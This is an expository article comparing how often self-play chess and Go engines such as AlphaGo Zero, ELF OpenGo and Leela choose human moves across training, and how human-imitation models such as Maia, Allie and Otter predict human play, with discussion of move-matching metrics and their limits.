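# Chess and Go Engines as Tests of Whether Self-Play Training Leads Toward or Away from Human Play

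## How self-play engines learn and how likeness to human play is measured

Self-play training is a kind of reinforcement learning in which a program plays games against itself and learns from the results. The best-known programs of this kind play chess and Go. They start with random moves and, within hours or days, play better than any human, without having seen any human games. Researchers can therefore partly measure whether a system trained only to win becomes more or less like human players.

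Self-play training could plausibly lead toward human play or away from it. People also try to win, and they have studied both games for centuries, so a program that finds good moves should find many of theirs. But people's choices also reflect habit and limits of memory and calculation, which self-play does not train a program to reproduce. The question is of some interest outside games too, because developers now apply a great deal of reinforcement learning to language models, which start from human text.

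Board games are unusually well suited to comparing AI decisions with human ones. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) lists three requirements for such a comparison: a task at which AI is already superhuman, a detailed record of many individual human decisions, and decision-makers of widely varying skill. Chess meets all three. Programs were clearly superhuman by 2005. People played more than a billion games online in 2019 alone, and servers such as Lichess, a free chess site, record every position, every move and the time each move took. Self-play training also provides checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different moments in its training. A full set of checkpoints is a series of players ranging from random to superhuman.

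The Elo rating is the standard measure of skill in both games. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Under the usual formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. A gap of 200 points gives about 75%, and a gap of 400 gives about 91%. Ratings from separate pools of players do not share a zero point, so a checkpoint rated 2700 from games against other checkpoints is not necessarily as strong as a human rated 2700.

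### The self-play loop

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the modern form of the method in 2017 with the Go program AlphaGo Zero. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe it, the program has one neural network, which takes in the board and its recent history and gives two outputs. The first is p, a probability for each possible move. The second is v, a number estimating who will win. The part of a network that produces p is the policy network, and the part that produces v is the value network. (Earlier programs had two separate networks, and the names have stuck.)

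The network's weights are random at first, so p and v are worthless. Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 training* (2018), a guide to an open chess engine built on the same method, notes that even the largely random games played at this stage end in a win, a loss or a draw. That result is the only outside signal needed for training.

Before each move the program runs a tree search, which means that it looks ahead through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero and its successors use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up the tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and keeps following whichever move a has the highest value of

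Q(a) + k · P(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average evaluation so far of positions reached through the move, P(a) is the move's probability from the policy network, N(a) is the number of earlier simulations through the move, ΣN is the total of those counts over all moves in the position, and k sets how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves that the policy network favours and shrinks as visits to them accumulate. The search therefore depends mostly on the network's probabilities at first and increasingly on the evaluations averaged in Q. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program averages the result, v, into Q for every move on the path.

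AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move during training, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then converted each move's visit count, N(a), into a new probability, π, proportional to N(a)^(1/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly π favors the most-visited move. For example, if the policy network gave three moves probabilities p of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search visited them 300, 1,200 and 100 times, then with τ = 1, π would be about 19%, 75% and 6%. The second move would replace the network's first choice as the most probable. In most positions, π is a considerably better guide to strong play than p.

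The program draws its move from π, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game is over. The rules then supply z, which is +1 for positions where the player to move went on to win and −1 where that player lost. Every position in the game becomes a training example made up of the board, π and z. Gradient descent, a procedure that changes the weights in small steps, reduces the loss

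l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, a sum over moves, is smallest when p equals π, so it trains the network to predict directly the move probabilities that the search took 1,600 simulations to produce. The third is a regularisation term of strength c that penalises large weights θ to keep the network from overfitting. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce a better π, and the cycle repeats. In its first three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, and a new checkpoint began generating the games only after winning more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current best.

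This loss trains p to match the program's own search and v to match the results of its own games, and no term rewards resemblance to humans. Outside knowledge was limited to the rules of Go (including how to score a finished game), the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. The designers even let the program fill in its own eyes, a beginner's blunder that all previous programs had ruled out by hand. If such a program ends up playing like a person, the likeness has to come from the game itself, because both can find the same good moves.

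Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games, using almost the same loss. They set π to 1 for the move the human expert played, took z from the result of the human game, and gave the value term a much smaller weight. Nearly the same setup can therefore produce either a model that imitates human players or a self-taught engine, depending mostly on where π and z come from.

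### The engines

The first AlphaGo started from human games. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained its policy network to predict expert moves in 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, then trained a copy further by self-play to win games. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. AlphaGo defeated the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and a later version defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, beat the Lee Sedol version 100–0. It also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human data. This result shows that starting from human data was unnecessary, but it does not isolate the effect of doing so, because Master also used handcrafted inputs.

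Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero, which they describe in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. z could now be 0 for a draw, and the latest network always generated the games, without first having to win a qualifying match. Chess training took about nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. AlphaZero passed Stockfish, the champion chess program at the time, after four hours, and later beat it by 155 wins to 6 in a 1,000-game match, with the rest drawn.

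DeepMind did not release its programs, and much of the outside research uses open-source ones. Leela Chess Zero re-creates AlphaZero for chess. KataGo is a similar program for Go, and Wu (2020) reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that it overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo's loss has extra terms for the final score and for which player owns each point on the board at the end of the game. The targets for those terms also come from its own games, so they add no human examples.

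Unlike AlphaZero, the version of Stockfish it played in its published matches relied on a hand-written evaluation formula. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this formula as a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish applied it to positions reached by an alpha-beta search, which skips any line provably worse than one already found. In the 2018 match, it searched about 60 million positions per second, against AlphaZero's 60,000. This version of Stockfish thus combined human concepts, written into its code, with far more calculation than any human could do.

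That contrast has since faded. In August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a neural evaluation alongside the classical one. The Stockfish team trained the network for version 14 partly on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, and it removed the handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, in 2024. A comparison between Stockfish and Leela in a paper from early 2020 therefore has a different meaning from one in a recent paper.

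### Counting matched moves

The most common measure of human likeness is move-matching accuracy, which is how often a model's first choice in a position from a human game is the move the human played. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard metric for emulating human play, and *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) defines it the same way. The choice of positions affects the score. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each, one for each 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900. They excluded the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and any move made with under 30 seconds left on the clock.

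No model can match human moves 100% of the time, because people play different moves in the same position. If 60% of players choose move A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C, the best possible predictor always names A and scores 60%. An engine that picks B scores 30%, even if B is exactly as good as A. A model's score in each position is the share of people who play its first choice, so the highest possible score on a whole test set is the average share of the most popular move.

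In the same example, a second human drawn at random from the same population would match the first with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. This is well below the 60% scored by a predictor that always picks A, even though a player who always picked A would be rather unlike the population. High move-matching accuracy therefore shows that a model predicts the typical move well, but not that its play over many games has the variety of human play.

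Self-play training may widen this gap. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo's search worked better with the network trained on human moves than with the stronger one improved by self-play. They suggested this was because humans spread their choices over several promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. A network can narrow its choices in this way without changing which moves it rates as reasonable, and its accuracy in predicting human moves will rise or fall depending on which of those moves it favours.

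Other scores relax the all-or-nothing count. *Otter* (2026), a paper on a model of human chess, also reports top-5 accuracy, the share of positions in which the human move is among the model's five most probable. *UniMaia* (2026) adds "expected accuracy", the average probability that the model gave to the human move. Giving credit for near misses is an improvement, but expected accuracy still rewards overconfidence. In the example above, a model that reproduces the 60/30/10 split exactly scores 46%, while one that puts all its probability on A scores 60%. The model with the correct split would score best if the logarithm of the probability were averaged instead, as in the policy term of the training loss.

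Nobody knows exactly how accurately a model could predict human moves in real games. Most positions from actual games occur only once, as Microsoft's *The human side of AI for chess* points out, so one can't count how often players choose each move, and even the same person may choose differently the second time. The limit also depends on what information the model has. If every beginner played A and every master played B, a model given the player's rating could score 100%, while one without it, facing equal numbers of each, could not beat 50%. The best predictors so far, which use ratings and recent moves, reach about 57% on one widely used chess test set. That figure is a lower bound on the accuracy possible there, and a fairer standard for an engine than 100%.

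An engine choosing at random among legal moves would match roughly 3% of human moves in chess, where a typical position allows about 35 moves, and well under 1% in Go, where it allows about 250. Much of any improvement over that baseline shows little about human likeness, because some positions have one obvious good move, such as taking back a piece, that any competent player would make, human or not. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every model they tested matched humans more often as the gap between the best and second-best moves grew.

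An accuracy figure for an engine is hard to interpret without knowing whether the moves came from the policy network alone or from the full search. The two can differ greatly in strength. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

Move-matching compares only the moves played, but researchers can look for human likeness in three other ways. They can search inside the network for concepts, which are functions that give each position a number or a yes/no value for something players talk about, such as king safety. They can compare the order in which successive checkpoints learn parts of the game with the order in which people learn them. They can also ask experts to judge the play, as DeepMind did. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) quotes the former world champion Garry Kasparov likening the program's dynamic style to his own.

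## How often self-play engines choose the human move as training proceeds

Self-play engines choose the human move more often as training proceeds, at least until they are very strong. In one Go program the match rate stopped rising early in training, while in chess it was still rising at the strongest checkpoint tested. The strongest networks matched 46% to 51% of human moves, a few percentage points below similar networks trained on human games.

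### Two Go programs

Silver and colleagues published the first of these measurements in their *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero. At each stage of training, they measured how often the network's top choice matched the professional's move in games from the GoKifu collection. They used the policy network alone, without search. They also tested a network of the same design that they had trained on human games.

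| Network | Training | Professional moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% |
| 40 blocks | Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% |
| 20 blocks | Human games, 3 days | 54.3% |

A block is a small group of layers, so the 40-block network is about twice as deep as the others. Without seeing a human game, the smaller self-taught network closed about nine-tenths of the gap between random play and the human-trained network in how often it chose the human move.

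The rise from 49.0% to 51.3% can't be attributed to longer training, because the size of the network changed too. In a separate experiment, Silver and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same fixed set of self-play games, and some predicted professional moves better than others. Still, a larger network that learned from about six times as many of its own games did not end up further from professional play.

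The human-trained network learned from amateur games on the KGS server. It matched 60.4% of moves in KGS games it had not seen, but 54.3% in the professional games. A network trained on professional games would probably have done better on the latter, so the gap of three to five percentage points probably understates how much better imitation predicts professional moves than self-play does.

The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves, yet the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggested from this that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". That may be true, but the move-matching figures are weak evidence for it. The gap of 5.3 percentage points amounts to about one extra matched move in every 19. A few moves can decide a game of Go, and move-matching gives them no more weight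 than routine moves, so one player can be far stronger than another while matching human moves nearly as often.

The self-taught networks predicted the winners of the professional games better than the human-trained network did. The mean squared error was 0.177 for the 20-block self-taught network and 0.180 for the 40-block one, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network. Calling every game even would score 0.25. (A sentence in the author manuscript gives the opposite ranking, which contradicts the manuscript's table.) The human-trained network was at a disadvantage because its training gave the prediction of winners only a hundredth of the usual weight. The result still shows that an evaluation learned entirely from self-play applies to human games.

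A second Go program shows the change over time more clearly, because its network stayed the same size throughout training. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's moves with those in 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015. The match rate reached about 46% after some 125,000 training steps and then levelled off, but the program kept getting stronger over the full run of 1.5 million steps. After about a million steps it was as strong as an earlier prototype that had beaten four top professionals by 20 games to 0, and by the end it won 60% of its games against that prototype.

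For most of its training, therefore, this program got stronger without matching professionals' moves more or less often. Its choices may still have changed, since it could have adopted some human moves while dropping an equal number of others. Tian and colleagues also found that the match rate settled at different levels in different parts of the game. They attributed this to greater ambiguity in the early moves, where a player has more reasonable options.

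Tian and colleagues' 46% is not directly comparable with AlphaGo Zero's 49.0%. The two figures come from different test games, and Tian and colleagues' validation tests used 1,600 search simulations per move by default, so the 46% may describe the program with search.

### Leela's checkpoints and weakened Stockfish

In chess, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also asked whether a checkpoint resembles human players of a particular strength. For each of nine rating bands, they drew 10,000 Lichess games in which both players belonged to that band. They left out opening moves, time scrambles, and the fastest formats, in which each player has a minute or less for the whole game.

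This design plots each engine's accuracy against human rating. If a checkpoint played like a person rated 1500, its curve should peak near 1500 and fall on both sides. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested eight versions from the fifth generation of Leela networks and reported the best result for five of them. The ratings in the first column come from Leela's internal scale, not Lichess.

| Leela checkpoint | Highest accuracy | Human rating band where it occurred |
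|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
| 1600 | 31.4% | 1100 |
| 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |

Weak checkpoints matched weak players best and strong checkpoints matched strong players best, as one would expect if self-play training passed through human skill levels in order. But each checkpoint's match rate varied little with the players' ratings. The 2700 checkpoint matched about 40% of moves whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so it did not correspond to any particular level of human play.

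The early checkpoints are especially poor models of beginners. The weakest one in the table matched 26.3% of the moves of players rated 1100, while even a version of Maia (the same researchers' human-imitation model) trained on players rated 1900 matched 46%. Beginners and early checkpoints both play badly, but mostly make different bad moves. CSSLab, the University of Toronto group behind Maia, notes that commentators had found early generations of Leela particularly human-like. If the commentators meant early checkpoints, these results are evidence against that view.

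Developers more often weaken an engine by limiting how far ahead it can search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried this with 15 versions of Stockfish, limited to depths from 1 to 15. The versions chose the same move as the human 33% to 41% of the time, and all of them matched stronger players more often than weaker ones. At depth 15, Stockfish matched players rated 1900 five percentage points more often than players rated 1100. Even at depth 1, it matched the strongest players in the test most often.

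Deeper search also did not steadily raise or lower how often Stockfish chose the human move. The best score was 39.1% at depth 1, 35.4% at depth 5, 39.8% at depth 9 and 41.1% at depth 15. Depths 11, 13 and 15 scored almost the same, despite considerable differences in playing strength. CSSLab describes the weakened versions as looking like ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise added.

Leela's strongest checkpoint matched human moves about five percentage points more often than the best Stockfish did, even though Stockfish's handwritten evaluation formula contains human concepts. Building in human concepts evidently does not guarantee that an engine will choose human moves. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of those concepts, because the two engines also search differently.

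McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also do not say in their paper whether Leela used search. The instructions in their code repository, *maia chess*, are to run Maia at a single node, which means without search, but they do not establish how Leela was run. The setting could matter a lot, since Maia's accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points with just ten simulations of search, and further simulations made no difference. Leela may respond differently because its network learns to predict the results of its own search, while Maia's learns to predict human moves. The rise in Leela's accuracy across checkpoints is more reliable than the accuracy at any one checkpoint, provided that every checkpoint ran with the same settings.

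Wizwand's *Move Prediction on Maia Advanced (test)*, a more recent benchmark listing with results from September 2024, reports that Leela versions labelled 1500, 2200 and 3200 chose the human move 44.5%, 44.0% and 44.3% of the time. If the labels mean what they did in 2020, stronger versions no longer match human moves more often. But the listing gives neither the search settings nor the exact networks, so its figures are less informative about training than the earlier ones. They cast some doubt on the earlier trend but do not refute it.

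Another listing, Wizwand's *Chess Move Prediction on LIF (omitting first 10 plies)*, covers five newer Leela networks. (A ply is one move by one player.) These networks scored between 27.6% and 29.9% on expected accuracy, while Maia and other human-trained models scored between 37.1% and 42.2%. Expected accuracy is not comparable with the move-matching percentages above. The Leela scores can't show the effect of more training because they come from different networks, not checkpoints from a single run, but they suggest that Leela's later development has not closed the gap with models trained on human games.

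### Agreement between engines

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also counted how often two models chose the same move across all the test positions. The table compares Leela's checkpoints with the version of Maia trained on players rated 1100 and with Stockfish at depth 15.

| Leela checkpoint | Same move as Maia 1100 | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 32% | 23% |
| 1600 | 39% | 28% |
| 2200 | 48% | 35% |
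| 2700 | 54% | 40% |
| 3200 | 57% | 47% |

As Leela improved, its moves agreed more often with those of both weak human players and strong engines. Both kinds of agreement could rise because weak humans and strong engines play many of the same sensible moves.

The strongest Leela agreed even more often with Maia 1900, a model of good amateur players, choosing the same move about 63% of the time. It agreed about as often with Leela 2700, its own earlier version (62%), but far less often with Stockfish (47%), an engine that would easily beat those amateurs. In this test, great strength did not push engines toward a single way of playing.

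This 63% is well above the 46.0% of actual human moves that the same checkpoint matched, mainly because Maia always outputs the move it rates most typical. Real players vary, so two models that both choose the most popular move agree every time but match only some of the players.

Some of the agreement may come from network design rather than human-like play. Maia uses a version of Leela's design, and networks of similar design may tend to choose similar moves even when they learn from different games. Leela's lead over Stockfish was about 17 points in agreement with Maia 1900 but only about 5 in agreement with real players. Real players are unpredictable, which would shrink any such lead, so the difference doesn't prove that design contributed to the agreement. The figures for real players are still the better guide to how human an engine's choices are.

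### Why agreement rises, and why it stops short

The simplest explanation for the rise is that people and engines both look for good moves. Once a network has learned to take undefended pieces and protect its own, it will make many of the moves that people make for the same reasons.

If this is right, engines should match good human moves more often than bad ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this by converting Stockfish's evaluations into chances of winning and measuring how much each human move reduced that chance compared with the best move. Models generally matched human moves more often when the loss was smaller. This would also explain why the strong engines did best at matching the highest-rated players.

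*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) provides evidence from far stronger players. Carlson used Stockfish to evaluate the 16 most likely moves according to Maia-3, the human-imitation model by Monroe and colleagues. A small additional network then adjusted Maia-3's probabilities using those evaluations. If top players' choices depend on calculation that Maia-3 lacks, an engine's evaluations should help predict those choices.

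Adding the engine's evaluations and some further training made the model better at predicting human moves. Its negative log-likelihood, an error score that is lower when a model gives more probability to the move the human played, fell by about 4% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 12% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 22% for those above 3000. Carlson traced the improvement to the evaluations by comparing results with and without them on the same training data. The error fell by less than 1% for players below 2800, but few of those positions came with engine evaluations, so this is not good evidence that engines don't help predict weaker players' moves.

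Cheating is a concern here because people who secretly use an engine play engine moves. Labelled bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied between 76% and 98% of the raw data above a rating of 3000. Carlson removed these accounts, which left 105 players at that level in the evaluation. The predictions improved for 91% of those players. Some undetected cheaters may remain, but they would have to be very common to explain such a broad improvement.

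Finding the same good moves as humans accounts for only part of an engine's ability to match their play. On players rated 1900, the strongest Leela matched 46.0% of moves and Maia 1900 matched 52.9%. Learning from human games thus added about seven percentage points, but even Maia missed about 47% of the moves. Much of this remainder is ordinary variety in human play, though stronger human-imitation models have since matched a larger share of moves.

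The seven-point gap between Maia and Leela reflects regularities in human play that Leela had not learned, some of which are mistakes. Maia almost always predicted both blunders and good moves more accurately than Leela did. Bad moves are predictable when people play them for the same reason, but the search during self-play training pushes a network to avoid them.

Maia's lead over Leela in predicting human moves probably does not come only from predicting mistakes. The lead stayed roughly constant whether a position had one clearly best move or several of similar quality. When several moves are about equally good, a model can predict people better by learning which ones they prefer, but training an engine to win does not reward it for sharing that preference.

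### What disagreement says about human skill

Gavin Leech used AlphaGo Zero's results to argue that experts are often wrong. Leech says AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any human and would choose a different move from a top professional about half the time, and infers that top professionals make suboptimal moves at least half the time. Leech also argues that humans should have come relatively close to mastering Go, because its simple rules and quick, objective feedback make it unusually well suited to learning. Experts in more complex fields should therefore make suboptimal decisions at least as often.

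Disagreement with AlphaGo Zero shows an error only if each position has a single best move and AlphaGo Zero finds it. If every position had two moves tied for best, and two perfect players each chose between them at random, they would disagree half the time without either making a mistake. With three such moves, they would disagree two-thirds of the time.

The rules of Go often leave several moves tied for best. The player who moves second usually receives a bonus that includes half a point, which rules out draws, so under perfect play every position is a win for one player. If the player to move is winning, any move that preserves the win is optimal in terms of the result. If that player is losing, all moves are equally good by this measure, because none changes the result against a perfect opponent.

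The argument also combines facts about two different players. AlphaGo Zero plays far beyond human level with search, but the 50% comes from its network without search. Silver and colleagues rated the bare network at 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui (3,144) and well below the version that beat Lee Sedol (3,739). So when the bare network and a top professional disagree, we can't assume the professional is wrong.

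The network trained to imitate people still chose a different move from the professionals 45.7% of the time. The self-taught networks differed from the professionals only three to five percentage points more often, so most of the disagreement that Leech attributes to human error also appears in the imitation network.

In a comment under the post, Leech says the argument is also weak because it treats a game as a set of independent moves. Two players with different but equally sound plans may disagree for many moves in a row, while one serious mistake can affect the result more than all those differences combined. Another commenter points out that AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning, not its margin of victory, so when ahead it may choose dull, safe moves that a person would not. Leech replies that people also had strong reasons to play for the win in the most important matches. This is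 a fair reply about motives, but it does not address positions in which several moves win.

Measuring how much each human move lowers the player's chance of winning would give a better estimate of human error. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did this in chess, counting a move as a blunder if it reduced that chance by at least 10 percentage points. This method depends on accurate engine evaluations, but it doesn't count a choice between two equally good moves as a mistake. It can also detect errors that move-matching misses, such as when a professional and a bare policy network choose the same bad move and a deeper search finds the refutation.

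## Models trained to predict what a human will play

Maia is an AlphaZero-style network trained on human games instead of games against itself. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg kept the policy and value outputs of Leela's network, but trained the policy output to predict the move a person played and the value output to predict the results of human games.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine networks, called Maia, one for each 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each learned from 12 million games, about as many as Leela needs to go from random moves to superhuman strength. Including the last six moves by each side in the input raised accuracy by about three percentage points. Search made the predictions less accurate, so Maia picks the move its policy network rates most likely.

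| Ratings Maia learned from | Highest accuracy | Human rating band where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| 1300 | 51.8% | 1400 |
| 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| 1700 | 52.7% | 1800 |
| 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Each version of Maia was most accurate near the level of play it was trained on, and less accurate for weaker and stronger players. Neither Leela's checkpoints nor the weakened versions of Stockfish showed this pattern. Most versions of Maia peaked slightly above their training level, probably because stronger players are easier to predict in general. Even in the worst pairing of version and player level, Maia matched about as many human moves as Leela did in its best result.

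Maia and Leela have the same basic design, so the difference in their choices comes mainly from what they learned to predict. Their networks differed in size, but Silver and colleagues' Go experiment supports the same conclusion using networks of identical size.

### Do weaker players have a style of their own?

The Maia developers were surprised that a network could specialise in weak players. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) explains that weak play might have been a mixture of good moves and random blunders, with weaker players blundering more often. The most popular move in a position would then usually be the same at every level, and a network trained on players rated 1900 would predict the moves of players rated 1100 as well as any other network. It did worse, so there is a distinct "1100-rated style".

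In one of the developers' examples, White can attack Black's queen with a tempting pawn move that gives up most of a large advantage. The versions of Maia trained on players rated 1100 to 1400 predict that move, while those trained on players rated 1500 and above predict the correct pawn capture.

Maia versions trained on players of different levels still choose the same move most of the time. Any two that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared agreed on 65% to 79% of moves, with the 1100 and 1900 versions agreeing least. No version agreed that often with Leela or Stockfish. Not all of the disagreement between Maia versions reflects differences between players, because separately trained networks may rank two almost equally popular moves differently by chance.

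*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by training one network for all ratings. The network takes both players' ratings as inputs, so it can use what it learns about one level to predict moves at the next. It was trained on 169 million games, mostly between players of similar strength, though uneven matchups were deliberately over-represented.

"Maia-2: A Unified Model for Human-AI Alignment in Chess" tested for coherence by checking whether the predicted probability of the best move rose at every step up in rating. It did in 27% of positions with Maia-2 and in about 1% with the original Maia networks. Changing the rating of the player to move altered Maia-2's first choice in at most 22% of positions, whereas Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 disagreed in 35%. These last two figures come from different positions, but they suggest that a good part of the disagreement among the original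 networks was noise. Changing the opponent's rating altered Maia-2's first choice in at most 6% of positions.

Maia-2's gain in accuracy was smaller than its gain in coherence. Tang and colleagues divided the original Maia test positions into three skill groups and reported an average accuracy of 53.3% for Maia-2, against 51.4% for Maia 1500, the best single version. But no single version was meant to cover every level. Taking each group's best result from the three Maia versions they tested gives an average of 52.4%, less than one percentage point below Maia-2.

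### Predicting mistakes

According to Maia Chess, even when a player makes a terrible move, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicts that exact move about 25% of the time, compared with about 3% for a random legal move. The developers suggest that this could help players improve, because a mistake that Maia predicts is probably a habit they can correct.

These models fail to predict most blunders. The paper on *Otter* reports that its model systematically underpredicts them and calls this a known limitation of all such models. This is partly because accuracy counts only the move a model rates most likely, so even a perfect model will miss every blunder in positions where most players find the right move. It can still give each blunder the correct probability, so a program that chooses its moves at random according to those probabilities will blunder about as often as people do.

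McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, but not which bad move they would play. Half the moves in the test set were blunders, so guessing would score 50%. The network scored 67.7% when it saw only the board and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings, the time left on their clocks and an engine's evaluation of the position.

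Another network was given positions that many people had faced and predicted whether more than 10% of those players had blundered. It was right 76.9% of the time, again on a balanced test. Combining many players' decisions removes much of the individual randomness, which may explain the higher score. Human error therefore depends partly on the position, although nearly all the positions in this test came from openings or endgames, because middlegame positions rarely recur.

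### Later models on a shared test set

Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, is designed like a language model. It predicts the next move from the sequence of earlier moves, without being given the board position. Its developers started with the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it on 91 million fast Lichess games. Allie learned the rules from these games alone. The move it rated most likely was legal in 99.9% of positions from random games, which are very unlike its training data, though this fell to 96.6% when the king was in check.

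Allie also predicts how long a player will think and when they will resign, neither of which move-matching measures. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the actual times. It resigned in 86% of the positions in which the human resigned and in 0.1% of those in which the human played on.

Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues released in 2026, again takes the board position as input. It processes the 64 squares in parallel and learns which squares matter to one another, such as those a rook's move apart. These connections change with the position, since a rook's path doesn't matter if there is no rook. Monroe and colleagues compared Maia-3 with earlier models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player typically has three to five minutes for the whole game.

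| Model | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% | 92 million in total |

A version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters scored 55.4%, so its design matters more than its size. Maia-3's lead over the original Maia may be somewhat exaggerated, because Monroe and colleagues list Maia as having no access to earlier moves, although McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg designed it to use them. If Maia ran without them in the test, its score was probably a few points too low.

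GPT-3.5's score is surprising because, as far as Allie's developers know, OpenAI did not train it specifically to play chess. They gave it each game in standard chess notation and asked for the next move. Learning to predict human text was evidently enough for it to predict human chess moves better than Maia, which was built for the purpose. Allie's developers point out that the comparison is unfair to both models, since GPT-3.5 is vastly larger and may have seen more chess games but was not designed for the task.

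Maia-3 improved most at predicting the moves of very strong players, beating the best earlier model without search by up to five points. For weaker players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues explain that weak play is simple but inconsistent, so a better model has little left to learn. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves requires more understanding of chess.

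### What game history and the clock add

Otter, released in August 2026, takes the last 20 moves and the time on the clock as inputs. Its developer tested three versions on the same positions from rapid games, which last roughly 8 to 25 minutes. The version given only the board and the players' ratings predicted 47.6% of moves correctly. Adding the earlier moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding the clock as well raised it to 55.2%. The clock added at least two percentage points at every rating level.

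Otter's final score can't be compared with those in the table, because its test used slower games and included opening moves. Its gain from history also looks unusually large. In Monroe and colleagues' experiment with the 5-million-parameter network, adding the previous seven positions raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and going back 31 positions raised it no further. The paper on Otter concludes that ignoring history is the main weakness of earlier models, but the gain could also be large because Otter's model was weak without history.

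Earlier moves in a chess game help to predict a person's next move because they show what the player is planning and how well that player tends to play. They matter little for choosing the best move, since the current position contains almost everything needed to find it. Monroe and colleagues found that earlier moves helped most in predicting weaker players.

### Steering an engine toward human moves

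*UniMaia* adds a side network to a strong Leela network, whose weights stay fixed. The side network reads a written description of the game, which may include the players' ratings or the opening, and adjusts Leela's calculations at each layer. These adjustments started at zero, so the combined model at first played exactly like Leela. Training on human games then updated the added parts, changing which moves the model played.

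On blitz positions from Allie's test set, Leela's network alone matched 41.3% of human moves, and UniMaia matched 55.5%. (Allie without search scored 56.4% in these tests, not 55.7%, so these scores are not directly comparable with those in the table above.) UniMaia reached its score with only about 67 million training positions, compared with more than 9 billion for Maia-2. This suggests that a self-trained network already contains much of the chess knowledge needed to predict human moves, even though it often chooses different ones. However, some of UniMaia's knowledge may have come from the language model that reads the descriptions, which had learned from chess games and commentary.

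When the description gives a rating far below those in the training games, UniMaia partly reverts to the stronger moves the engine would otherwise play. Small changes in the description's wording can also change its moves.

Monroe and colleagues conclude more broadly that "human compatibility and task performance need not be opposing goals". They also used the Maia-3 design in Leela, where it added more than 100 Elo points over an older network of similar size. But the Leela network was a separate one that learned from games an earlier Leela had played against itself, while Maia-3 learned from human blitz games.

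Their results therefore show that a design well suited to chess helps with both tasks, not that one trained network can do both at once. The Leela network in the UniMaia tests has the same kind of design as Maia-3, but on its own it matched human moves less often than even the original Maia. This is partly because Leela receives no information about the players' ratings, but most of the difference between a humanlike network and an engine evidently comes from the training data.

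### Models of individual players

Players with the same rating have different habits. *Introducing Maia* describes training an existing Maia network further on one person's games. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) reports that these personal models were on average 4 to 5% more accurate than the best ordinary Maia for each player, and Maia Chess reports accuracy of up to 65% for some players. Some of what looks like randomness in a group of players is therefore consistent personal preference, which a model given only a player's rating can't predict.

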